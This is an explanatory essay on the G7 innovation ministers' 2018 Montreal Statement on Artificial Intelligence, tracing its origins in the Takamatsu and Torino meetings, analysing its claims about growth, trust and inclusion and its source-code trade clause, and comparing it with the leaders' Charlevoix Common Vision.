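# The G7 Innovation Ministers' 2018 Montreal Statement on Artificial Intelligence

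## The G7, its earlier texts on AI, and the Montreal meeting of March 2018

The G7 Innovation Ministers' Statement on Artificial Intelligence, or Montreal Statement, is a brief, legally non-binding text that ministers from seven rich democracies and the European Union adopted in Montreal on 28 March 2018. In it, the ministers called for "human-centric" AI and linked economic growth, public trust and inclusion. The countries' leaders then adopted the Charlevoix Common Vision that June, and the Global Partnership on AI, a body of governments and experts, began in 2020.

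The drafters in Montreal built on the results of two earlier meetings, in Takamatsu, Japan, in 2016 and in Torino, Italy, in 2017, and worked as part of a conference about jobs. This background helps explain much of the statement's wording.

### The G7 and the status of its texts

The Group of Seven consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*, six of them first met in 1975 to discuss inflation and a recession brought on by the oil embargo. Canada joined a year later, and the European Union has participated fully since 1981. The group has no charter or secretariat. Its work falls to whichever country holds the presidency, which rotates annually among the seven.

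The host therefore has considerable power over what the group discusses. On 14 December 2017 the Prime Minister of Canada (2017) announced five themes for 2018: growth that works for everyone, jobs of the future, gender equality, climate and oceans, and a more peaceful world. AI was not a theme of its own, so it would have to fit under one of these.

G7 texts come from two levels of government. Leaders meet at a yearly summit and adopt texts on behalf of their whole governments. Ministers meet by field in the months before, and their statements cover only their own portfolios. Each level also passes work to the other. The ministers' Torino Declaration (G7, 2017) records that leaders had asked them that May to work out one part of a plan on innovation and skills. The year before, the Japanese minister Sanae Takaichi had promised to send her colleagues' results to the summit, according to the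 transcript in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016). Leaders can take up such results or ignore them. They can also fail to agree among themselves, as in 2025 and 2026, when the summits ended without a joint communiqué.

Neither kind of text is law. In *The Group of Seven*, Germany's Federal Ministry of Health describes G7 decisions as "not legally binding" but politically weighty, because many other countries and international organisations look to them. No parliament ratifies a G7 statement, no court applies it, and no permanent staff checks whether members keep to it. The G7 (2016) ministers in Takamatsu promised to follow up their declaration "at the Presidency's discretion", so the next host could drop any subject.

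Even a non-binding text gives officials wording that seven governments can accept, and they reuse it in later texts. One example is the clause on data localization laws, which require companies to store or process data inside the country. In Takamatsu the ministers opposed "data localization requirements that are unjustifiable taking into account legitimate public policy objectives". They repeated the clause almost word for word in Torino, and it appeared again in Montreal as part of a statement on AI, in Annex B of the G7's *Chairs' Summary* (2018).

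### Takamatsu, 2016: Japan's proposed principles

Japan brought AI to the G7 as a subject for common rules. On 29 and 30 April 2016, Takaichi, the minister for internal affairs and communications, hosted the group's ministers for information and communications technology (ICT) at their first meeting in that format in 21 years. Google's AlphaGo program had recently beaten a grandmaster at the board game Go. Two weeks before the meeting, The Japan Times (2016) reported that the government planned to present an estimate of AI's economic return to Japan, around ¥121 trillion by 2045. It also reported concern that AI could one day threaten people.

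Takaichi's proposal was a one-page handout from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, titled *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It lists eight principles for people who research and develop networked AI. They should be able to explain and verify how a system behaves (transparency), keep it under human control, make it robust and safe, and protect privacy. They should also respect human dignity in their research, give users real choices and be accountable to those affected.

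It is not entirely clear how strict Japan first meant its AI proposal to be. Before the meeting, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* reported that the government wanted international rules "with which AI developers will have to comply". Two years later, a ministry official, Tsuchiya (2018), described the same proposal in *Towards AI Network Society* as a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework. The newspaper may have overstated the plan, or Japan may have softened it later.

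Accounts of the outcome also differ, but on AI the ministers agreed to little more than further discussion. Tsuchiya wrote that the participating countries "agreed to her proposal", while Takaichi told reporters that day that she was generally supported in calling for further discussion, as The Japan Times (2016) reported. Edward Vaizey, the British minister, praised Japan's "very sensible approach" at the closing press conference and offered to help refine the principles. The joint declaration does not include the eight principles and mentions AI only once, in paragraph 27, in a list of emerging technologies alongside the Internet of Things, big data analytics, 5G and robotics. The ministry's own summary, *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and Communications Technology* (2016), says that the ministers "agreed" on data localization, but that on AI "Japan proposed".

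Japan continued its work domestically through the Conference toward AI Network Society, a panel of outside experts convened by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. On 28 July 2017 the ministry published the panel's "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions", which it announced in *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The draft had nine principles. Under the new one, collaboration, developers were asked to consider whether their systems could connect and work with other systems.

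The draft's "basic philosophies", as listed in Tsuchiya's slides, now made clear that countries should share the guidelines as "non-binding soft law" and avoid an excessive burden on developers. The wording on controllability, transparency and security had also softened. In the 2016 handout, for example, the principle of controllability meant "ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans", while in the 2017 version, as Tsuchiya summarised it, developers should "pay attention to" controllability.

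### Torino, 2017: "human-centric AI"

Italy held the presidency in 2017, and its ICT and industry ministers' meeting on 25 and 26 September produced the Torino Declaration. The declaration deals with the "Next Production Revolution", a term for how digital technologies, new materials and new processes were together changing the way firms make things. Most of its 58 paragraphs are about small businesses, broadband, technical standards and intellectual property. AI has its own heading with a single paragraph, in which the ministers wrote that they shared "the vision of human-centric A.I." and that this kind of AI "drives innovation and growth".

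Two earlier texts had used similar adjectives. The leaders' plan from May 2017 was "people-centred", and the first of the basic philosophies in Japan's July draft was to achieve "a human-centered society". It is unclear which of them, if either, the drafters had in mind.

Annex 2 of the declaration, which the G7 (2017) ministers called a "multistakeholder exchange", develops the idea over about a page. In G7 usage, "multistakeholder" means that companies, researchers and civil society take part as well as governments. The annex does not define human-centric AI. The closest it comes is a promise to advance the technology "in harmony with our laws, our policies and our values", under which each government would follow the laws and values it already has.

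The ministers then acknowledged the importance of four things:

1. that policymakers, industry and civil society research and understand the economic, ethical, cultural, regulatory and legal issues AI raises;
2. the discussions already under way on matters from growth and job creation to accountability, privacy and safety;
3. exploring multistakeholder approaches to policy and regulation;
4. a better understanding of how the whole of society can share in AI's potential, and of how workers will get the skills to use it.

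All of this is a request for study and discussion. The annex gives developers no specific instructions, so in that respect it is weaker than even the softened Japanese draft, which had sentences beginning "Developers should". The ministers cited Japan's guidelines by name, but as an example of events at which people had exchanged views. Several of the Japanese principles appear only as topics in the second point. The fourth point, on skills, would suit the next presidency best.

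The ministers looked to the OECD for the conversation. The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies that researches policy and sets non-binding standards. It held a conference on AI with Japan's ministry that October. In January, Saez (2018) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* that the organisation would begin analytical work early in the year and might then develop a non-binding, high-level framework for governments.

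### Montreal, 27–28 March 2018

Canada put AI under the second of its five themes, "Preparing for jobs of the future". Its preparatory discussion paper, the *G7 public engagement paper*, lists AI alongside advanced robotics, 3D printing, synthetic biology and clean technologies. The seven questions at the end of the paper cover topics such as retraining, safety nets and talent, but do not mention AI.

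The meeting took place at the Hotel Bonaventure. The Government of Canada's *G7 Ministerial on Preparing for Jobs of the Future* (2018) names the hosts as Patty Hajdu, the employment minister, and Navdeep Bains, the minister of innovation, science and economic development, joined by Jean-Yves Duclos, who was responsible for families and social development. Employment and innovation ministers held separate discussions and then a joint session. Some participants had been working on AI for a while, including Andrus Ansip, a vice-president of the European Commission, and Matthias Machnig, the German state secretary, who had both been in Takamatsu. According to a Commission press release in Eesti Elu's *European Commission Vice-President Andrus Ansip and European Commissioner Marianne Thyssen participate* (2018), Ansip was due to co-chair the session on AI and meet Michael Kratsios, the deputy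 US chief technology officer, on the sidelines.

In its *2018 G7 "Preparing for Jobs of the Future" Ministerial Meeting Recommended Outcomes* (2018), the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, asked the G7 to promote AI and coordinate investment in research, and warned that "speculative regulation can chill innovation". The trade unions asked that workers not bear the burden of digitalisation, and they welcomed the joint format. TUAC's *L7 Evaluation of the Outcomes of the G7 Innovation and Employment Ministerial* (2018) records invitations to the joint session and to parts of the employment ministers' discussions, but none to the separate talks of the innovation ministers, who issued the AI statement.

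The results came out as a Chairs' Summary, that is, the hosts' account of the discussion, with three annexes.

| Annex | Subject | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| A | Employment | A temporary task force on the future of work; an online forum for sharing policies, hosted by the OECD; work against violence and harassment in the workplace; up to 500 student placements in AI, paid for by Canada |
| B | Artificial intelligence | The Montreal Statement, in the name of "the Innovation Ministers of the G7" |
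| C | Stimulating innovation | A catalogue of national schemes for skills, new technologies, growing companies and easier business rules |

Annex A has the most definite promises. Canada set aside $3 million over three years for the student placements, with wage subsidies of up to 70 per cent, to a maximum of $7,000, for women and members of other underrepresented groups. In Annex C, governments mostly report on their own measures, from a €10 billion French innovation fund to Italian tax credits. The firmest decision on AI was to hold a multistakeholder conference in Canada that autumn.

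The jobs theme clearly influenced how the ministers presented AI. The summary's section on innovation uses the phrase "barriers to labour force participation" three times, twice in connection with AI. The ministers hoped the technology would help remove such barriers, and the autumn conference was to discuss how. The Montreal Statement also opens with productivity, ageing populations and the skills people will need, and its first footnote refers to a study of automation and Canada's workforce. Two years earlier, Takaichi's page had dealt with what developers owe to people their systems might harm, whereas the 2018 texts focused on workers who might lose a job to AI or, with the right training, find one. Canada had also decided that every ministerial meeting of its presidency would include a gender-based analysis, which probably helps explain why inclusion became one of the statement's three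 main subjects, alongside growth and trust.

A theme set by the host can narrow a subject, but it can also persuade reluctant governments to take part. Bains told reporters that there was overall consensus even though the United States had focused on removing regulations to speed up innovation. Skills and growth were easier to agree on than rules for developers would have been. In June, the leaders endorsed their own AI text, which the Prime Minister of Canada's website also placed under the jobs theme.

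### What the press made of it

Press coverage of the Montreal meeting focused more on workers and gender than on AI. The Canadian Press news agency's first-day story, *G7 labour ministers look to set plan for tech disruption in workforce* (paNOW, 2018), reported an estimate presented at the meeting that automation could eliminate up to 15 per cent of G7 jobs within two decades. It also reported the OECD's warning of "a hollowing of the middle" as mid-skilled work declined. The agency's second-day story, *Workplace sexual harassment discussed at G7 meeting about workplace disruption* (rdnewsNOW, 2018), led on harassment and mentioned AI in only part of one sentence near the end. The National Observer also put gender first, gave the AI statement one sentence, and complained that ministers had spent little time on clean-energy jobs.

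The French agency AFP led on AI, with the headline *G7 nations agree on a 'common vision' for AI* (2018). The Government of Canada's own announcement, *G7 Employment and Innovation Ministers prepare for jobs of the future* (2018), said more cautiously that the ministers had agreed on a statement "to continue advancing towards a common vision".

AFP also connected the meeting with the Cambridge Analytica story, which was then in the news. Earlier that month Christopher Wylie, a Canadian whistleblower, had revealed that the British firm, which was linked to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Duclos said at the closing press conference that many people, including some around the G7 table, were worried about it, and that the speed at which companies could now gather and use data might lead to "loss of control and loss of ownership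 of personal data". AFP explained that this mattered for AI because machine learning depends on data.

The Chairs' Summary and its annexes do not mention the scandal. The Montreal Statement includes a commitment to "respecting privacy as a fundamental value", which repeats words the ministers had used in Torino six months before, though a reader in March 2018 could easily have taken it for a response to Facebook.

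## What the Montreal Statement says and how its argument holds up

The Montreal Statement lists privacy as one of eight ways to encourage people to trust and adopt AI. Like most of the ministers' concerns, safety, accountability and inclusion appear mainly because they would help AI spread, which would help the economy.

### Three aims, six commitments and three next steps

The G7 ministers began by discussing productivity and skills, listed earlier declarations they stood by, and then set out three aims, which they described as interconnected.

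On economic growth, the ministers expected "market-led AI innovations" to benefit all their countries in fields including health, farming and security. Governments would help by encouraging entrepreneurs, preparing workers for change and keeping markets and information flows open.

The ministers listed eight ways to build trust in AI and encourage its adoption: raising public awareness of its benefits, bringing more women into the workforce, making products safe and reliable, considering effects on citizens (including privacy) early, ensuring accountability, supporting industry-led safety processes, preventing harmful misuse, and providing guidance on when people should intervene in automated decisions.

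The ministers wanted companies, governments, academics and civil society to discuss AI together, along with groups representing women, LGBTQ people, ethnic and religious groups, people with disabilities, old and young people, and Indigenous people. They argued that this would broaden public support for AI, allow everyone to benefit from it, make the systems more representative and useful, and help people from all parts of society contribute to innovation.

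The commitments come under the words "G7 members will endeavor to", so each is a promise to try. In shortened form, the ministers would:

1. invest in research and support AI businesses and workers facing automation, through measures such as academic exchanges, lifelong learning, access to capital and the removal of "unjustifiable administrative and regulatory barriers";
2. encourage research on social problems, growth and ethics, including bias in datasets and automated decision-making, and discuss the results widely;
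3. support efforts to tell the public about AI's benefits and "broader implications";
4. safeguard privacy, invest in cybersecurity, enforce privacy law, inform people how existing law covers AI's use of their data, and promote safety research by industry;
5. open government data to AI developers, improve datasets, cooperate on data sharing and support voluntary technical standards;
6. circulate the statement around the world.

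None of the six commitments has a budget, a deadline or a measure of success. Many readers may not have seen them, because the copy of the G7 (2018) statement on the University of Toronto's website omits the bulleted lists and breaks off after "will endeavor to".

The statement's three next steps were to further its objectives, support multistakeholder dialogue with the OECD's help, and hold a conference in Canada that autumn. Only the conference is specific enough to check, and it took place on 6 December, according to the Government of Canada's *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. Duclos told reporters, according to AFP, that the innovation ministers had agreed on "a list of best practices". That list is in Annex C, which covers innovation in general. In the AI statement, the ministers promised only to share such practices.

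### The argument

The ministers did not number their premises, but the reasoning behind the three aims goes roughly like this:

- AI will bring large economic gains.
- Markets will deliver those gains if governments keep trade open and help people acquire skills.
- The gains depend on people adopting AI, and people adopt what they trust.
- Trust depends on safety, privacy, accountability and inclusion.
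- So governments that want growth should promote all of these together.

The third premise is partly inferred. The ministers called "trust in and adoption of AI" necessary for growth and treated them as one aim, without saying outright that adoption requires trust. But if people will adopt AI whether or not they trust it, the economic case for safety and accountability is much weaker. There are other reasons to want safe AI, such as protecting the people it might harm. The ministers mentioned such reasons when they called privacy "a fundamental value" and spoke of preventing harm, but they did not base their argument on them.

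### Will AI add "trillions of dollars" a year by 2030?

The ministers wrote that AI "is expected to generate trillions of dollars" a year for the world economy, possibly as soon as 2030. Their footnote cites only *Sizing the prize*, a 2017 report by the accounting and consulting firm PwC. The report estimated that AI could make world GDP up to 14 per cent higher in 2030, a gain of $15.7 trillion at 2016 prices. PwC staff rated nearly 300 possible uses of AI and fed the results into a model of the world economy. About $6.6 trillion of the gain would come from higher productivity and $9.1 trillion from consumers buying better and more personalised products.

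PwC was fairly open about the figure's limits. It called the figure the potential "size of the economic prize" and said it was not a direct estimate of future growth. It compared a world with AI to a baseline that continued historical rates of technological change, and admitted that some of AI's contribution might only keep economies on that baseline. It had also not yet tested what would happen if products improved less than it assumed, although more than half of the 2030 gain depended on how consumers responded to those improvements. PwC also had a commercial interest, since it wanted the research to help companies make a "compelling business case" for investing in AI.

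The ministers replaced PwC's "could" and "up to" with "is expected to", but their figure was much lower, since "trillions" could mean as little as two trillion.

The closest later comparison is *The global impact of AI* (2025), by Cerutti, Pascual and five other economists at the International Monetary Fund. They estimated that AI would raise world GDP by between 1.3 per cent and nearly 4 per cent over ten years. PwC's figures imply a world economy of about $112 trillion in 2030 without AI. On that base, the IMF economists' range is $1.5 trillion to $4.5 trillion, and they expected the gain to take until the mid-2030s. The ministers' "trillions" is consistent with that range, at least at its upper end, but their date looks early, and PwC's 14 per cent is more than three times the higher estimate.

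| Source | Place and period | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | World, 2030 | GDP up to 14% higher |
| Cerutti and colleagues | World, over ten years | GDP 1.3% to nearly 4% higher |
| Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* | G7 countries, over ten years | Labour productivity growth 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points a year higher |
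| Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* | United States, 2030 | GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher, depending on the scenario |

The ministers also thought AI might bring new growth "especially in countries struggling with an aging population". Japan and Italy have the oldest populations in the G7, yet the OECD economists Filippucci and colleagues expected them to gain least, at 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year, against 0.4 to 1.3 for the United States and the United Kingdom. Finance, software and professional services, where AI can help most, make up a smaller part of the Japanese and Italian economies, and firms there are likely to adopt AI more slowly.

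These estimates may already be too low. The lowest ones from Filippucci and colleagues assume the abilities that language models had in 2023. Small differences in such assumptions can change the results a great deal. Two influential papers from 2024 put different inputs into the same formula, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3, according to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

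In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic's research institute, published three scenarios for the United States. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that in these scenarios GDP at the start of 2030 would be $34.10 trillion, $36.34 trillion or $44.44 trillion, compared with $33.56 trillion without AI. AI would add about half a trillion dollars in the weakest scenario and trillions in the other two, in one country alone.

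Economists outside the AI companies tend to expect less growth than the most dramatic of these forecasts. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist forecast yearly US growth of 2.5 per cent, about half a percentage point above the usual medium-term projections. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026), who describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI", considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. The ministers' loose claim has therefore held up better than the report they took it from, though the outcome in 2030 is still uncertain.

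Output could grow without markets spreading the gains as the ministers hoped. PwC expected China, which is outside the G7, to receive $7 trillion of the $15.7 trillion. Within countries, Brown reported that income shifts from workers to investors in all three of the Anthropic scenarios. In the extreme one, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and workers together earn about what they would have earned without AI, even though the economy is about a third larger. The ministers promised training and guidance for people "at risk of being left out", but did not discuss how to divide the gains between wages and profits.

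### Does adoption need trust?

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with part of the funding from the consulting firm KPMG. They found that 66 per cent of respondents used AI regularly, but 54 per cent were wary of trusting it. Because the survey was online, it may have overstated how many people in each country use AI, but that would not explain why so many users had doubts.

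The change over time is stronger evidence. Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. By the second survey, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI had risen from 34 to 71 per cent, and the share who used it at work from 54 to 67 per cent. Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom had some of the largest increases. Over the same two years, people in most of the 17 countries came to see AI as less trustworthy and grew less willing to rely on it. Adoption should not have risen while trust fell if trust were strictly necessary for adoption.

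Comparing countries gives the ministers' argument some support. In emerging economies, 57 per cent of people trusted AI and 80 per cent used it regularly, compared with 39 and 58 per cent in advanced economies. Trust may well encourage use, or good experiences with AI may build trust. Training could also raise both, since people in emerging economies reported more of it. A survey of this kind cannot distinguish between these explanations.

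It is easier to defend a weaker premise, that trust helps adoption but people will use a tool they distrust if it is useful enough or they feel they have to. Respondents had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety or its effects on society, and half of employees feared being left behind if they did not use it. Two in three employees relied on AI's output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Those mistakes are a good reason to care about safety even when adoption is going well, and the ministers could have given this kind of reason in 2018 without making any claim about trust.

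The survey gives more support to the premise that trust depends on safeguards. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model, the strongest influence on trust was whether people thought that laws and safeguards were adequate and that the organisations behind AI would act in the public interest. Four in five people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system with assurances such as human oversight, reliability monitoring or independent checks. These are questionnaire answers, though, and people's behaviour since 2022 suggests they will not always wait for such assurances.

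### Who was to provide the safeguards

In the statement, the ministers used "industry-led" or "led by industry" four times, referring to processes to make design safer, guidance on human intervention in automated decisions, dialogue with the wider public, and technical standards. For the guidance and public dialogue, they wrote "notably those led by industry", which allows for efforts led by others. They also gave governments many tasks, including funding research and enforcing privacy law, but proposed no new rules for AI developers.

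If the aim is trust, leaving much of the safety work to technology companies is an odd way to pursue it. Gillespie and colleagues later found that people in most countries preferred regulation by government, or by government and industry together, to self-regulation by industry. People in advanced economies also had less confidence in technology companies than people elsewhere did. But the ministers had no such survey in 2018, and companies had most of the technical knowledge at the time.

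The ministers went along with much of what companies had requested. In its one-page paper for the meeting, the Information Technology Industry Council cautioned the G7 against "getting ahead of domestic policymaking" and asked for rules that protect consumers from "actual harms". It also wanted flexible workers, with training from both government and the private sector. The ministers referred people to existing national law, promised to remove unjustifiable barriers and wrote at length about skills.

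Elsewhere the ministers went further than the trade association had asked. They wanted to prevent misuse that "could cause harm", which covers more than harm that has already occurred. The statement also addresses bias, privacy, accountability and under-represented groups, none of which appear in the association's paper. In that paper, the association wrote of companies and governments working together and did not ask for industry to lead on anything. It also did not mention data localization or source code, the subjects of the statement's most specific passage in favour of business. The companies may have raised these subjects elsewhere, but the paper is weak evidence that they dictated the statement.

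### What "human-centric" rules out

The ministers took the phrase "human-centric AI" from Torino and, like their predecessors, did not define it. They came closest when they called it a vision "which requires care in the development and deployment of this promising technology". In the fourth commitment, they paired it with a business goal, promising privacy and security measures "as a means to promote human-centric AI and commercial adoption of AI".

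It is hard to name an AI system that the statement excludes. Suppose a government used AI to identify everyone at a demonstration from video footage. Under the statement, the government should respect "applicable frameworks for privacy and data protection", but it would meet that condition if national law allowed the practice. If critics called it misuse, the government could reply that the ministers never defined misuse and that they named security among the areas where AI would do good.

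The G7 ministers made no reference to human rights. Such a reference would have given the critics stronger grounds for objection, because rights such as privacy and peaceful assembly exist in international law and can be cited against a national law. Ten weeks later, the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reaffirmed the Montreal text and called for human-centric AI "grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth". The addition suggests that at least Canada and France thought the Montreal text could have a firmer foundation. It is unknown whether anyone proposed such a reference in Montreal and met resistance.

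Developers would still be acting against the spirit of the Montreal version if they ignored bias in their data or released a product without considering its effects on citizens. It describes a way of working and sets few limits on what people may build.

### The clause on data and source code

Under the heading of growth, the ministers opposed two kinds of trade barrier. One was unjustified data localization, in the wording they had used since Takamatsu. Laws that keep data in one country matter to AI companies, which often want to combine data from several countries to train a system. The ministers accepted that a "legitimate public policy" might justify such a law but did not say who decides, so a government that keeps health records within its borders can declare its own reasons legitimate.

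The other barrier concerns source code, the instructions that programmers write and that companies usually keep secret. The ministers opposed "generally applicable policies" that require a company to reveal or hand over the source code of mass-market software before entering a market. They added that governments have a legitimate interest in assessing the security of such products. A company that hands over its code risks having officials pass it to a local competitor.

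The likely model is Article 14.17 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that twelve countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, signed in 2016. The article bars members from demanding the transfer of, or access to, source code owned by a person from another member country as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. It too covers only mass-market software. The United States withdrew in 2017, but the remaining eleven countries kept the article in a revised agreement signed less than three weeks before the Montreal meeting. Japan's entry in Annex C is further evidence of the link, since it describes work with "like-minded countries" to "prohibit compulsory access to, or transfer of, source code".

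The treaty's exception covers software used for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, while the ministers' exception concerns security assessments. The treaty also binds its members, who can bring disputes under it, whereas the Montreal clause only records what seven governments and the European Union oppose.

A country might demand the source code of every imported operating system before allowing its sale. This is the policy the ministers had in mind, since it covers mass-market software and shuts out any company that refuses. The country could answer that it needs the code to look for security flaws, and the clause partly supports that answer. But it would have to explain why it needs every company's full code when it could test the products or inspect only those it buys for sensitive uses. Under Article 14.17, it could demand the code of software used in critical infrastructure,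 but not of software for ordinary home computers.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a harder case. Under Article 74(13), the authorities that supervise products on the market can obtain the source code of a "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes many systems for hiring staff or assessing credit. They must give reasons and need the code to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. They must also have first exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. A company can therefore start selling its system without showing anyone the code. Many high-risk systems are also specialised products that a court would hesitate to call mass-market software.

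For these reasons Article 74(13) is probably compatible with the Montreal clause, although a company could still object. Some hiring software is sold off the shelf to thousands of employers, and a provider that refuses a valid request may have to withdraw its product, which makes access to the code a condition of staying on the market. The ministers also recognised an interest only in assessing security, while a European authority may want the code to check a system's accuracy or whether people can oversee it. Those checks are close to the "mechanisms to ensure the accountability of AI systems" that the ministers recommended for building trust, but they did not say whether accountability or the protection of source code should prevail when the two conflict.

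## The leaders' version: the Charlevoix Common Vision of June 2018

Ten weeks after the Montreal meeting, the G7's leaders adopted their own text on AI, which dropped the source code clause's exception for security checks. They met on 8 and 9 June 2018 in La Malbaie, in the Charlevoix region of Quebec. Their *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* has a short preamble and twelve numbered commitments. Much of the wording comes from the Montreal Statement, which the leaders cited by name.

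### The twelve commitments

The commitments fall into four groups:

- Trust, privacy and safety (1, 2, 6, 10 and 11): protect privacy, invest in cybersecurity, fund research that earns public trust, encourage industry to deal with bias and misuse, and provide guidance on when people should intervene in automated decisions.
- Skills and jobs (3 and 8): support lifelong learning, apprenticeships and retraining, especially for women and people at risk of being left behind.
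- Participation (4, 5 and 9): involve women and under-represented groups in making and running AI, hold discussions with companies and civil society, and encourage investment that opens opportunities to everyone.
- Business and trade (7 and 12): promote the use of AI by small companies and by companies outside the technology sector, and keep markets open.

The ministers had promised only to "endeavor" to do things. The leaders wrote "commit to", which sounds firmer, but most of the verbs that follow are "promote", "support" and "encourage", and commitment 1 begins with "Endeavour". They were firmer in commitment 11, where they promised to "ensure" that AI respects "applicable frameworks" for privacy, meaning rules that already apply. Like the ministers, they set no budgets or deadlines.

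### What the leaders kept, added and dropped

Commitment 1 repeats the fourth of the ministers' six commitments, on privacy, cybersecurity and safety research, nearly word for word, with three small changes. The leaders listed promoting human-centric AI and commercial adoption alongside these measures, whereas the ministers had promised the measures "as a means to promote" both. The leaders added that governments would protect privacy partly through "the development of appropriate legal regimes", which allows for new laws as well as the enforcement of existing ones. They also put "appropriate" before "enforcement", which gives governments some room to enforce less.

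Elsewhere the differences are larger.

| Subject | Ministers, March 2018 | Leaders, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for harm | Accountability | Accountability and liability |
| Bias | In datasets and in people's dealings with AI systems | "Gender and other biases", and harmful stereotypes |
| Who should take part | Women, LGBTQ people, ethnic and religious groups, people with disabilities, old and young people, Indigenous people | Women, "underrepresented populations and marginalized individuals" |
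| Government data | Open it to AI developers | Not mentioned |
| Technical standards | Voluntary, international and led by industry | Voluntary standards for digital security only |
| Next steps | A conference that autumn; dialogue supported by the OECD | Dialogue, with no date or organiser |

Liability is more demanding than accountability because it concerns who pays when a system causes damage. The leaders encouraged industry to invest in AI "while addressing issues related to" liability and several other problems, but they proposed no liability rules.

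The leaders added gender equality as a fourth aim beside growth, trust and inclusion. In commitment 9, they hoped that investment in AI would help unpaid caregivers, "the majority of whom today are women", a group the ministers had not mentioned. This again reflected the host's influence. In a closing statement, the Prime Minister of Canada (2018) said he hoped gender equality would remain a theme of every later presidency.

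The leaders named fewer groups than the ministers had, but gave them a bigger role. The ministers had wanted these groups in the discussion about AI, while the leaders wanted them as "creators, stakeholders, leaders and decision-makers". The shorter list still disadvantages the groups it dropped, because an Indigenous organisation, for example, could quote the Montreal Statement to its government, but under the Common Vision it would first have to argue that it represents a marginalised group.

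Industry is also less prominent in the leaders' version. The ministers mentioned industry-led efforts four times and the leaders once. The leaders also dropped the promise to remove "unjustifiable administrative and regulatory barriers". Their preamble instead refers to a "predictable and stable policy environment", which they said the Montreal Statement had recognised. The closest phrase in the ministers' statement is "predictability in commercial relations", in the passage on trade, so the leaders turned a point about trade into a condition for everything else.

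The Common Vision mentions human rights once, in the preamble, in a list of challenges that AI could help with. Two days earlier, the Government of Canada had published its joint statement with France, which called for AI "grounded in human rights". The Common Vision presents human rights as something AI might help to protect, but does not use them to limit what people may do with AI. It would give a critic of police face recognition little more support than the Montreal Statement would.

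### How the trade clause changed

The ministers' clause on source code covered only mass-market software and accepted governments' interest in security checks. The leaders removed both qualifications in commitment 12.

The ministers' clause covered only mass-market software, but the leaders wrote of "source code disclosure", which covers specialised products too. Suppose a health ministry allows hospitals to buy an AI system for reading scans only if the manufacturer shows its source code to a government laboratory. If a few dozen hospitals buy the system, it is hardly mass-market software, so the ministers' clause would not have applied.

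If the product had been mass-market software, the health ministry could have told the ministers that it was looking for security flaws. The leaders did not give the ministry that justification. They ended the sentence with the need for "effective protection and enforcement of intellectual property rights", which a manufacturer would cite to justify refusing.

They also added "forced technology transfer", which usually means that a government makes a foreign company share its know-how with a local firm in return for market access. This was one of the main US complaints about China in 2018, although the leaders did not name China. The addition widens the clause beyond source code. If the health ministry told the manufacturer to give a domestic partner its trained model or training methods, the leaders' wording would cover the demand, though the ministers' wording probably would not have.

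Some changes help the health ministry. The ministers had opposed "generally applicable policies", meaning rules that apply to every company, while the leaders wrote of "addressing discriminatory trade practices". A rule that treats domestic and foreign manufacturers alike is not obviously discriminatory, so the health ministry could argue that commitment 12 does not apply to it. The manufacturer would reply that the leaders gave source code disclosure as an example of discrimination.

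In the phrase "unjustified data localization requirements and source code disclosure", the word "unjustified" may apply to both items or only to data localization. If it applies to both, patient safety would be a reasonable justification for requiring disclosure. That argument would have been easier to make if the leaders had kept the ministers' reference to "legitimate public policy objectives".

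The leaders' clause is therefore broader than the ministers' but less precise, and on the whole it is better for companies. Some qualifications may be missing because the leaders had to fit the subject into one sentence, but that would not explain why they added technology transfer and intellectual property.

### Did the United States withdraw from it?

Trump left the summit early. After Trudeau criticised US tariffs at a news conference, Trump responded on Twitter that he had "instructed our U.S. Reps not to endorse the Communique" (Tobias, 2018, in *In Context*). The Japan Times (2018) wrote that Trump had backed off from an agreement "he signed hours before".

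The communiqué, the summit's main joint text, endorsed the Common Vision in its section on jobs. The leaders wrote that they did so "to realize the benefits of artificial intelligence", according to the copy in Midknight Review's *Here is the full text of the G7 Communique* (2018), a post on a pro-Trump blog. If the US had agreed to the AI text only through this sentence, Trump's tweet would have withdrawn that agreement.

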